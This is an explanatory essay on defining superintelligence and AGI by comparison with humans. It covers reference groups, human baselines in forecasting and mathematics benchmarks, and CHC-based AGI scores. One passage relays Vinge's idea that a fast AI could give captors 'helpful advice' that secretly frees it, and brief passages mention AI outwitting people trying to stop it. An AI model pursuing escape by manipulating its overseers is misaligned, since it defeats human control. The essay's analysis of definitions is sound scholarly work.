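# Defining superintelligence by comparison with human abilities

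## What superintelligence has been defined to mean

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition matters because forecasters are trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive and campaigners want to stop anyone from building it. Some people use the term more loosely (the US government has begun writing "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind), but the debate centres on a comparison between a machine and people.

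A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as translating a letter from German. An ability is whatever lets a person or a machine do many related tasks. For example, someone who can translate the letter, summarise a German contract and understand the jokes in a German novel has the ability to read German. Testers infer abilities from performance on tasks, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as 500 school algebra problems and an answer key. If 200 adults attempt those problems and average 61 percent, then 61 percent is the human baseline, and a program that scores 75 percent has beaten it. The baseline depends on who is tested, so the same program might fall below it if the testers recruited engineering students instead.

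Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that could take over a bookkeeper's job and, a few months later, pick up a paralegal's with no more help than a new employee gets. The term has never been precise. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points to experts who debate whether AGI is decades away and others who argue that it has already arrived.

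Part of the difficulty is that machines do not acquire abilities in the order people do. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others. A system's capability profile is its set of scores on a list of tasks, and the profile is jagged if some scores are far above human level and others are below it. For example, a model has a jagged profile if it proves a research-level theorem but then loses track of which character in a short story is holding the keys. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), performance is also uneven within single domains, with brilliant answers alongside mistakes that hardly any person would make.

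### Three definitions and the questions behind them

Discussions of superintelligence usually go back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon, and defined it as a machine which "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that it would be the last invention people needed to make, because a machine that surpassed them at designing machines could design its own successors. This argument requires only part of the definition, since it would also apply to a machine that was superb at designing machines but poor at history. Much of the rest of the paper was about how to build an ultraintelligent machine. Good offered a theory of how brain cells group into assemblies, and guessed that the first such machine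 would run on vast artificial neural circuitry.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with scientific creativity, and left open what the intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious. To estimate when it might arrive, he calculated the processing power of the human brain. About 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses carrying 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal, come to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹⁴ using data on the human retina. If processors kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015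 and 2024.

Those are figures for matching one human brain, though. Neither "much smarter" nor "practically every field" enters the calculation anywhere. Bostrom got from human level to superintelligence by a separate argument: AIs would help to build better AIs, and even without that, faster chips would soon give what he called weak superintelligence, a mind with about the abilities of a human brain but much quicker. (In a postscript of 2008 he added that, all things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent.)

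Bostrom's wording changed over the years. In his *FAQ* (1998), the machine "greatly outperforms" the best brains, where the paper had "much smarter". This replaces a trait with something a tester could in principle observe. The version most people now cite comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence, as quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is now with "humans" rather than the best brains. Bostrom called this definition tentative. In the book, he was interested in what would bring superintelligence about and what would follow from it.

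Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) notes that they avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about its meaning. Early in the book, they define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". A later passage, which appears in *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, more carefully defines a superintelligence as a mind that is "much more capable than any human". The comparison covers "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem", except problems without "room to substantially improve over human performance".

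Prediction here means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, that the two differ in how they can be scored. A forecast has a natural score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days like today. A forecaster who reports a probability *p* of rain then earns, on average, 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.8, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The scores also add up consistently, so "grey and wet" gets the same total whether the examiner treats it as one question or two.

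Steering can't be scored this way until somebody names the destination. A drive that ends at the supermarket is a success if the driver wanted groceries and a failure if the driver wanted the emergency room. Only the prediction half of this definition therefore comes with a unit of measurement, which is more than Good or Bostrom supplied, although someone still has to choose which forecasts to test.

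### Five blanks

The definitions all count a machine as superintelligent if it does sufficiently better than people at enough things. Anyone applying one to an actual system has to specify which people, which things, how much better, under what circumstances, and how many of those things are enough.

The reference group is the set of humans with whom the machine is compared. It can be unclear even when a definition seems to specify it. If Good's phrase is read activity by activity, it compares the machine with the best chess player at chess, the best diplomat at diplomacy and so on, a combination of abilities that no one person has ever had. Other definitions go further, such as a 2026 Google DeepMind definition that compares the machine with large collectives of human experts.

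The definitions describe the tasks as "intellectual activities", "fields" or "domains of interest", but nobody has listed them, and the last phrase leaves open whose interest counts. The definitions express the margin over humans with the adverbs "far", "much" and "greatly". "Much better" could become a number in chess, which has a rating scale, but general wisdom has no such scale.

Conditions are the time, tools and money that each side gets. A machine can beat a person over ten minutes but lose to the same person given a month and a library. Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework, as described by AISafety.info, makes time explicit by grading tasks by how long they take a human. A 1-second AGI can recognise the objects in a picture, while a 1-month AGI can do things like develop a new app or review scientific papers. The older definitions don't specify a time limit, but people applying them can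 assume one without saying so. Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do badly in many fields. He pointed out, for example, that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That is true, but "real-time" sets a time limit that his definition doesn't include, and the scientific community could correspond rather well if it had a month for each reply.

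The last blank is the aggregation rule, which turns a whole capability profile into one verdict. "All" allows no failures, while "practically every" allows some unstated number. A system that beats everyone on 95 tasks out of 100 fails the strict rule. Whether it passes the lenient one depends on how many exceptions the author intended, and perhaps on which ones.

The table shows how far each definition fills the blanks. "Open" marks what the author left for the reader to settle.

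| Blank | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Any individual, however clever | The best human brains | "Humans"; which ones is open | Any individual |
| Tasks | All intellectual activities; list open | Fields, with three named; the rest open | "Domains of interest"; list open | Steering and prediction problems with room to improve; list open |
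| Margin | "Far"; size open | "Much"; size open | "Greatly"; size open | "Much"; size open |
| Conditions | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Aggregation rule | Every activity | "Practically every"; exceptions open | "Virtually all"; exceptions open | "Almost every"; exceptions open |

Good is the only one of them to give a complete aggregation rule, but taken literally, it makes his definition impossible to satisfy. Noughts and crosses is an intellectual activity, and a careful ten-year-old already plays it perfectly, so no machine can far surpass human play. Good obviously did not mean to rule out superintelligence this way, and any sensible reader will exclude such games, but that requires deciding which tasks belong on the list. In the 2025 definition, the clause about room to improve makes this exclusion explicit. Applying it requires some idea of how well a task could possibly be done,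 which nobody knows for social skills or scientific creativity.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to their book, distinguishes "superhuman AI" from superintelligence. Superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals but may still lose to them at a few tasks. Superintelligence is AI with which neither individuals nor real-world groups of humans could compete in any practically important domain. This definition widens the reference group to include groups of humans and loosely specifies the margin as large enough that competing is pointless, but it introduces another undefined term, "practically important". Yudkowsky and Soares add that the book mostly uses "superhuman AI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably.

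### A chess program and AlphaFold

The form is easy to apply to Stockfish, a chess program that, in the terms of *If Anyone Builds It*, steers a chessboard better than any individual human can. Nearly every blank can be filled in without dispute. The reference group can be the world champion, the task is winning at chess, and the conditions are those of an ordinary match. As for the margin, Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that a person playing Stockfish could not foresee its moves but could easily foresee who would win. Because there is only one task, there is nothing to aggregate, and Stockfish is superhuman at chess without qualification.

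A system that surpasses humans only in a narrow domain is not a superintelligence if the definition requires breadth, the "general" in general intelligence. Bostrom did allow for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess, Go and shogi. They describe Deep Blue as the narrower of the two, which seems right and means that breadth comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat an intelligence as more general when it can predict and steer across more domains. But the number of domains depends on how they are divided, and a list with enough board games on it would make AlphaZero look broadly capable. AlphaZero has mastered three domains if each game counts separately, and one if all board games count as a single domain.

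Whether AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, counts as superhuman at finding protein structures depends on which humans it is compared with and what they are allowed to use. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, lists protein structure prediction among the fields where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says AlphaFold is not a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. Both judgments are reasonable. A biologist with only the sequence and an afternoon has little chance of finding the structure, but a team with a laboratory and many months can work it out by experiment. AlphaFold is enormously faster and cheaper than the laboratory, but it cannot score higher on accuracy, because researchers mark its predictions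 against experimental structures of this sort. The row for the conditions of comparison is the only one in the table where every entry reads "open".

None of this affects the extreme cases. Stockfish and AlphaFold are too narrow to qualify however one fills the other blanks, and a machine far ahead of every person and institution at everything with room for improvement would qualify on any reasonable filling. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they call their definitions very rough but good enough for their book, and they are probably right, since the book is about the extreme case. The definitions are much less useful for a system with uneven abilities, where changing the reference group or dropping a few tasks can change whether it qualifies. Genewein and colleagues describe current models this way, as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

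Even an exact definition of superintelligence might pick out the wrong machines. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking. This machine fails Good's definition but could still conquer the earth. The essay instead asks whether a machine can outwit people who are trying to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. It remains unclear whether anyone can fill the five blanks for reasons better than taste, and whether the systems that then qualified would be the dangerous ones.

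## Which humans the machine is compared with

The reference group could be the median adult, a trained professional, the best living expert on each task, a large organization or all of humanity. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, though the steps between them are uneven, and the later groups bring time, money and coordination as well as talent. A system can beat one group at a task and lose to the next. Forecasting is a useful example because members of the public, professionals and whole teams have all competed with machines at it.

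### From the median adult to the best expert

The median adult on a task is the one in the middle when all adults are ranked by how well they do it. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI as a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models already are.

Language models have passed the median adult at forecasting. On ForecastBench, people and models assign probabilities to future events, such as movements in prices or economic statistics. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked the public's median forecast 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when no language model was above it. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, still ranked first, with a Brier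 score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better.

Superforecasters can stand in for trained professionals, although they are unusually good ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them by July 2026. The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone, when they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. A reader of the institute's 2025 results had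 complained that the comparison instead favored the humans, because it set one model against the median of a whole crowd, which is usually more accurate than any single member. Both complaints are fair, because the human side was a crowd whose members hardly conferred, which is probably harder to beat than one superforecaster and easier to beat than a team.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old forecasts by having ten professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots each season. In spring 2026, the pooled forecasts of the ten leading bots were roughly as good as the professionals' pooled forecasts. Over 99 questions, the bots trailed by 1.25 points a question, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals still scored better than every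 bot.

Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by the summer the team gap had fallen to 0.26 points and only four professionals were ahead of every bot. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". That is about right for pooled forecasts. If "top human" means the best individual, those four professionals are a reason to doubt it, although a single season's ranking of individuals depends a good deal on luck.

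Requiring a machine to beat the best living expert on each task is a much stricter standard, since no human could come close to meeting it. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that one person can learn only a small share of the fields people work in, and that nobody can easily transfer everyone's skills into one person, whereas a machine could in theory hold them all. Genewein and colleagues accept the consequence that a system that only equalled experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

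Stockfish passes this test at chess. In mathematics, a system passes on a particular problem if it solves that problem after the best mathematicians have tried and failed. Genewein and colleagues list several such results from 2026. One is a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Another is a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer. It is harder to say whether these systems beat the best experts at mathematics as a whole, because a list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts, and part of a mathematician's job is to find questions worth asking.

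*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* rates a machine by how rare a person would have to be to match it, rather than choosing a group for comparison. On the IQ scale, about one person in six scores above 115 and one in 750 above 145. This puts all individual humans on a single scale, but the scale ends at about 195, the expected top score among eight billion people. It also can't include organizations, which do things that no individual could do, however rare.

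### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues define an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They judge a collective by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size.

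To make the standard more concrete, they ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for 10 years, with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform groups like this and take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". For a group of 20,000, this means the ASI would produce better results within a year than the group would with 200,000 person-years of work.

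No present system does this across virtually all tasks, and it is hard to name even one task on which a system clearly does. Chess is a doubtful example. Programs could already beat the world champion in 2010, so the experts could use one, and 20,000 of them would presumably improve it a great deal in ten years. The contest would then be between two programs, and it is unclear whether today's Stockfish would win. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate because mathematicians had worked on such questions for decades without finding one, although tens of thousands of them never worked on it together.

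The comparison specifies a date because people can do more as their tools and textbooks improve. At the extreme, they could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues consider this clearly against the spirit of the term. They judge that ten years would not be enough for people starting in 2010 to build one.

The problem is older than language models. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, guessed that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. The problem has since become much more pressing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. A tester measuring what mathematicians can do must now decide whether to let them use AI, and if not, whether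 the result still reflects what they can do in their normal work.

Limiting the humans to tools from 2010 also denies them every non-AI invention since then, including CRISPR gene editing, which biologists developed in 2012. A machine with a modern laboratory might therefore beat the imaginary biologists partly because it has better equipment. One could instead let the humans use everything except AI, but then somebody would have to decide whether a search engine or a chess program counts as AI. A cutoff date is cruder but avoids that decision.

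All of humanity would be the hardest opponent. Since Genewein and colleagues already recruit from the whole population, using all of humanity would mainly add more people, more time, and the institutions and machines that people actually have. If those machines include the AI under test, the AI can at best draw, because its opponents can always give it the task.

*Human ≠ AGI* also proposes an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually identically alone and together with a large group of humans. The definition doesn't need to specify a date for the humans' tools, because whatever tools they have, they can also use the system itself. Stockfish already meets this standard in chess, since a person who overrules one of its moves is far more likely to weaken its play than improve it. The paper predicts that the same will happen generally,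 with the human half of any partnership becoming a "useless bottleneck".

Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition for two reasons. It might be much harder to meet, because people may keep finding ways to get more out of AI long after it has surpassed every research field of 2010. It also encourages the mistaken conclusion that people would have no role left, when humans would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find useful. The second reason also points to a flaw in the definition itself. A family planning a move to another city, for example, knows things about what it wants that no planner can work out alone. Adding the family improves the plan however clever the planner is, so the system fails to meet the definition for a reason unrelated to its ability.

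### Speed, numbers and quality

A machine can outdo a group of people by thinking faster, being more numerous or thinking better, and Bostrom's 2014 book names each of these. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

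In 1998 Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. The collective form allows groups to qualify, but only if they surpass every group that exists. The word "current" also ties the comparison to a date, though less precisely than "2010" does. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains why a corporation falls short on the other two forms. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, because the work divides into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute. And although nobody can test it, it is hard to disagree that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

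According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, the three forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the other two, but differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at. In the guide's example, someone looking for a fact on the internet finds it ten times sooner by working ten times as fast, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one.

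One objection is that the first two forms are just ordinary thinking with better equipment. A sorting office that adds a night shift processes more letters, but we wouldn't call it more intelligent. Vinge drew a similar distinction when he called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after experiencing a thousand years of a dog's life. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is more intelligent. He also pointed out that if an agent and its whole environment sped up together, nothing would change from the agent's point of view.

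But the world does not speed up along with the machine. Hutter himself observed that an agent which runs faster than its surroundings can think longer about each decision and should decide better, and he concluded that it is not easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Vinge thought even the weak kind would be enough to defeat confinement, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its captors would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

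The objection is therefore stronger against the word "intelligence" than against the definitions, which mostly compare performance. A faster mind performs better under a deadline, but without one only quality matters. Even quality depends partly on time, because it concerns tasks that humans cannot do "in practice", such as a calculation that would take someone ten thousand years.

### Whether a million copies are enough

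Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. *AGIs as collectives* likewise suggests that it might be useful to treat a large group of cooperating AGIs as one AGI, with abilities beyond those of any member. It then seems that anyone with a human-level system and enough computers can get a superintelligence by running a million copies.

A million copies working at human speed do a million years of work in one year, five times as much as 20,000 experts do in ten years. If each copy is as good as an expert, the copies should easily outperform the experts at any task that divides into independent pieces, such as checking every line of a very large program for errors. If each copy is only as good as the median adult, which is all that Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI requires, the copies would do worse than the experts at most tasks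 that need expertise. For example, a million people who cannot follow a proof in algebraic geometry cannot write one by working together.

In other work, each step depends on the result of the last, so a million copies may take as long as one. To do ten years of such work in one year, the copies would also have to think ten times faster, and even then they would have to wait for physical processes such as the growth of cell cultures.

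The little evidence on whether numbers alone help is not encouraging. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the top bot alone trailed the professional team by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, while a team of the top ten trailed by 0.26. However, these bots were not copies of one another. Each larger team added weaker bots, and Metaculus combined their forecasts without letting them confer. Adding identical copies would not lower the standard, but the copies would share the same systematic errors, so pooling their answers would cancel only random ones.

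Human science is a closer parallel, since scientists confer with one another. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used several lists of important advances to calculate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organization. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The disagreement matters here because copies of one mind might be much easier to organize than a profession, but they would have no more easy discoveries left to make than human scientists do.

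A million fast copies of an expert-level system would probably meet even the DeepMind standard on a wide range of tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* goes further and treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, arguing that any AGI can take all three of Bostrom's forms. This confuses what a system could do on enough hardware with what it does on the hardware it has. If only ten copies of an expert-level system can run at once, together they are something like a small team of experts with a very wide range of skills.

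### How testers collect human baselines

Testers cannot realistically hire 20,000 experts for ten years to compare them with a machine, so human baselines come from people they can find and pay, often for a few hours. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, a report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It should also give their results, describe the conditions and resources they had, and note any differences between their test and the machine's. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as the scores of earlier models.

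Reports on other kinds of test often leave most of this out. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks in visual question answering, where a person or model answers questions about a picture. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and about 28 more gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and only one mentioned their screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that the original testers may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the reports.

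Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much a human baseline depends on who is tested and under what conditions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 Epoch AI gathered around forty strong undergraduates and subject experts at MIT and gave them, in eight teams, four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could use the internet but not AI. To motivate them, Epoch AI paid prizes of up to $1,000 to the winning teams and $150 to the other participants.

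The average human team solved 19 percent of the problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent, or five problems. Together, however, the teams solved 35 percent, including all five that the model solved, which put humans comfortably ahead. Epoch AI thought the 19 percent figure slightly understated human ability, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. It thought the 35 percent figure slightly overstated it, because humans had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one.

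Epoch AI thought participants might also have done substantially better with more time. Those who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes on each. The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Correcting for this raised the human figures to about 30 and 52 percent, but the same correction gave the model 37 percent, when it had scored 19 percent on the full benchmark. Epoch AI rightly put little weight on the correction. Models have improved a lot since o4-mini, so the result is now mainly of interest for its method.

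### Changing the verdict without changing the people

In the FrontierMath competition, the verdict depended on whether the machine was compared with the average team or with all the teams together. Kang and colleagues showed that the verdict can also change when the people stay the same. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks and reduced each to a choice between two answers, so that guessing would score 50 percent. Their main baseline came from 100 people they recruited online, who were much closer to ordinary adults than to experts.

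Each person answered questions under four conditions. In the hardest, they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, about long enough to get the gist of a scene but not to look around it, and read the question afterwards. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. The other two conditions mixed these arrangements. Average accuracy was 66.9 percent in the hardest and 81.0 percent in the easiest.

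Kang and colleagues then gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen scored higher than people who had only glimpsed the picture, and six scored higher than people who had read the question and taken their time. The other seven were superhuman or subhuman depending on a detail that almost none of the 101 benchmark reports had mentioned. (Several of the 20 models were small or several years old, so the count is not a measure of how well the best current systems see.)

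The easier condition is fairer, since a model also has the question when it processes the picture. Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard, but they warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, their participants reached only 60.6 percent in the easiest condition, while the paper that introduced V* reported a human score of 98.95 percent. The two scores come from different selections of questions with different numbers of answer options, but a model that scored 80 percent would look superhuman compared with the first and poor compared with the second. Kang and colleagues' participants probably scored lower because some details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. On one V* question, 13 of the 14 models that read the picture and question together chose the right answer, while no more than two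 out of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues advise testers to let people zoom in on such pictures or to label the human score as limited by the display.

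## Lists of human cognitive abilities used as a yardstick

A tester who has chosen which humans to compare an AI with still has to choose the tasks, which Good and Bostrom never listed. But psychologists have been cataloguing human mental abilities for about a century, and several groups of AI researchers have adapted the psychologists' lists.

### How psychologists make a list

Many of these adaptations start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on statistical analysis of test scores, not on a model of how the brain works. Carroll alone analysed more than 460 data sets.

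Suppose 1,000 adults take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, mentally rotating shapes, and predicting how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. A psychologist calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation is 0.64 between the two word tests and between the two shape tests, but 0.32 between each word test and each shape test.

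Factor analysis explains a pattern like this with a few underlying quantities, called factors, that are not measured directly. In the simplest model, a person's vocabulary score is 0.8*V* + *e*, where *V* is the person's level on a verbal factor and *e* is the part of the score specific to that test. (All the quantities except *e* are in standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.) If reading comprehension also depends on *V* with a weight of 0.8, the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do. A spatial factor *S* explains the shape tests in the same way. The correlations between verbal and shape tests fit the model if *V* and *S* correlate at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

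Since the factors correlate, the psychologist can repeat the procedure on them and get a hierarchy. The version of CHC theory in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad abilities above them and a general factor, *g*, at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, visual processing, long-term storage and retrieval, and smell.

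After the calculation, researchers have to name each factor by looking at what its tests have in common, such as "verbal ability" for vocabulary and reading. They also don't all agree on how many factors there are. According to *M3GIA* (2024), which presents a test for AI models based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, only nine of the theory's 16 broad abilities have substantial consensus.

### The AGI score of 2025

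Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, based a score for machines on CHC theory. They count a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They start with human psychology because they consider humans the only existing example of general intelligence. One of the 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, is a psychologist who helped develop the current form of CHC theory.

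"A Definition of AGI" leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, in order to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. It divides the rest into ten domains worth 10 percent each, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
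| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
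| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

To adapt the human tests, Hendrycks and colleagues went through the narrow abilities in each domain, described a task for each and gave examples. For some tasks they also set a pass mark on an existing exam or benchmark. In science, for instance, a model earns a point each for physics, chemistry and biology if it gets the top grade in that subject on American Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for university credit. It can earn at most two points, because the aim is to test for a decent knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. An essay score of 4 out of 6 on the GRE, a test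 for admission to graduate school, is worth three points. For common sense, a model must exceed 85 percent on one benchmark about everyday physics and 80 percent on another about everyday morality, with search tools switched off.

Passing a test is usually necessary but not sufficient for credit, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This should make the definition last longer than any fixed benchmark, since a company can't train its model on questions that nobody has written yet. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders can arrive at different totals. The score of 57 therefore depends partly on the grader's judgment, and another laboratory might not reproduce it exactly.

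*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this approach highly for specifying its reference group precisely, which seems generous. The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take it, and most adults never take one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, not simply someone with a college degree. A lawyer who has forgotten her calculus and can't keep a beat would score below 100, although most people would call her a well-educated adult.

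The most striking result is GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks require a system to retain what it has recently learned, for example by recalling an earlier grocery list or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed during the week. GPT-5 had learned an enormous number of facts in training but retained nothing lasting from its conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Users can work around it by pasting the earlier material into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, but the researchers argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

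The zero's effect on the total depends on how the domains are divided. The 16 broad abilities include one that covers both long-term storage and retrieval, and two for knowledge, one general and one specialist. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into two domains and merged knowledge into one. If they had kept the original boundaries, GPT-5's two memory scores would average to 2 and its 9 for knowledge would count twice, giving a total of 64 instead of 57. The memory split is still sensible, because GPT-5 could retrieve a good deal but store nothing.

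They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole capability profile. (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored GPT-5 with a rule that gives less credit to uneven profiles.)

### Models since GPT-5

GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, but in August 2026 the website on which Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The question of whether AI had reached AGI became pressing in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. It compares Astra's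 results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and concludes that some of the proposed dimensions have not been directly evaluated on Astra.

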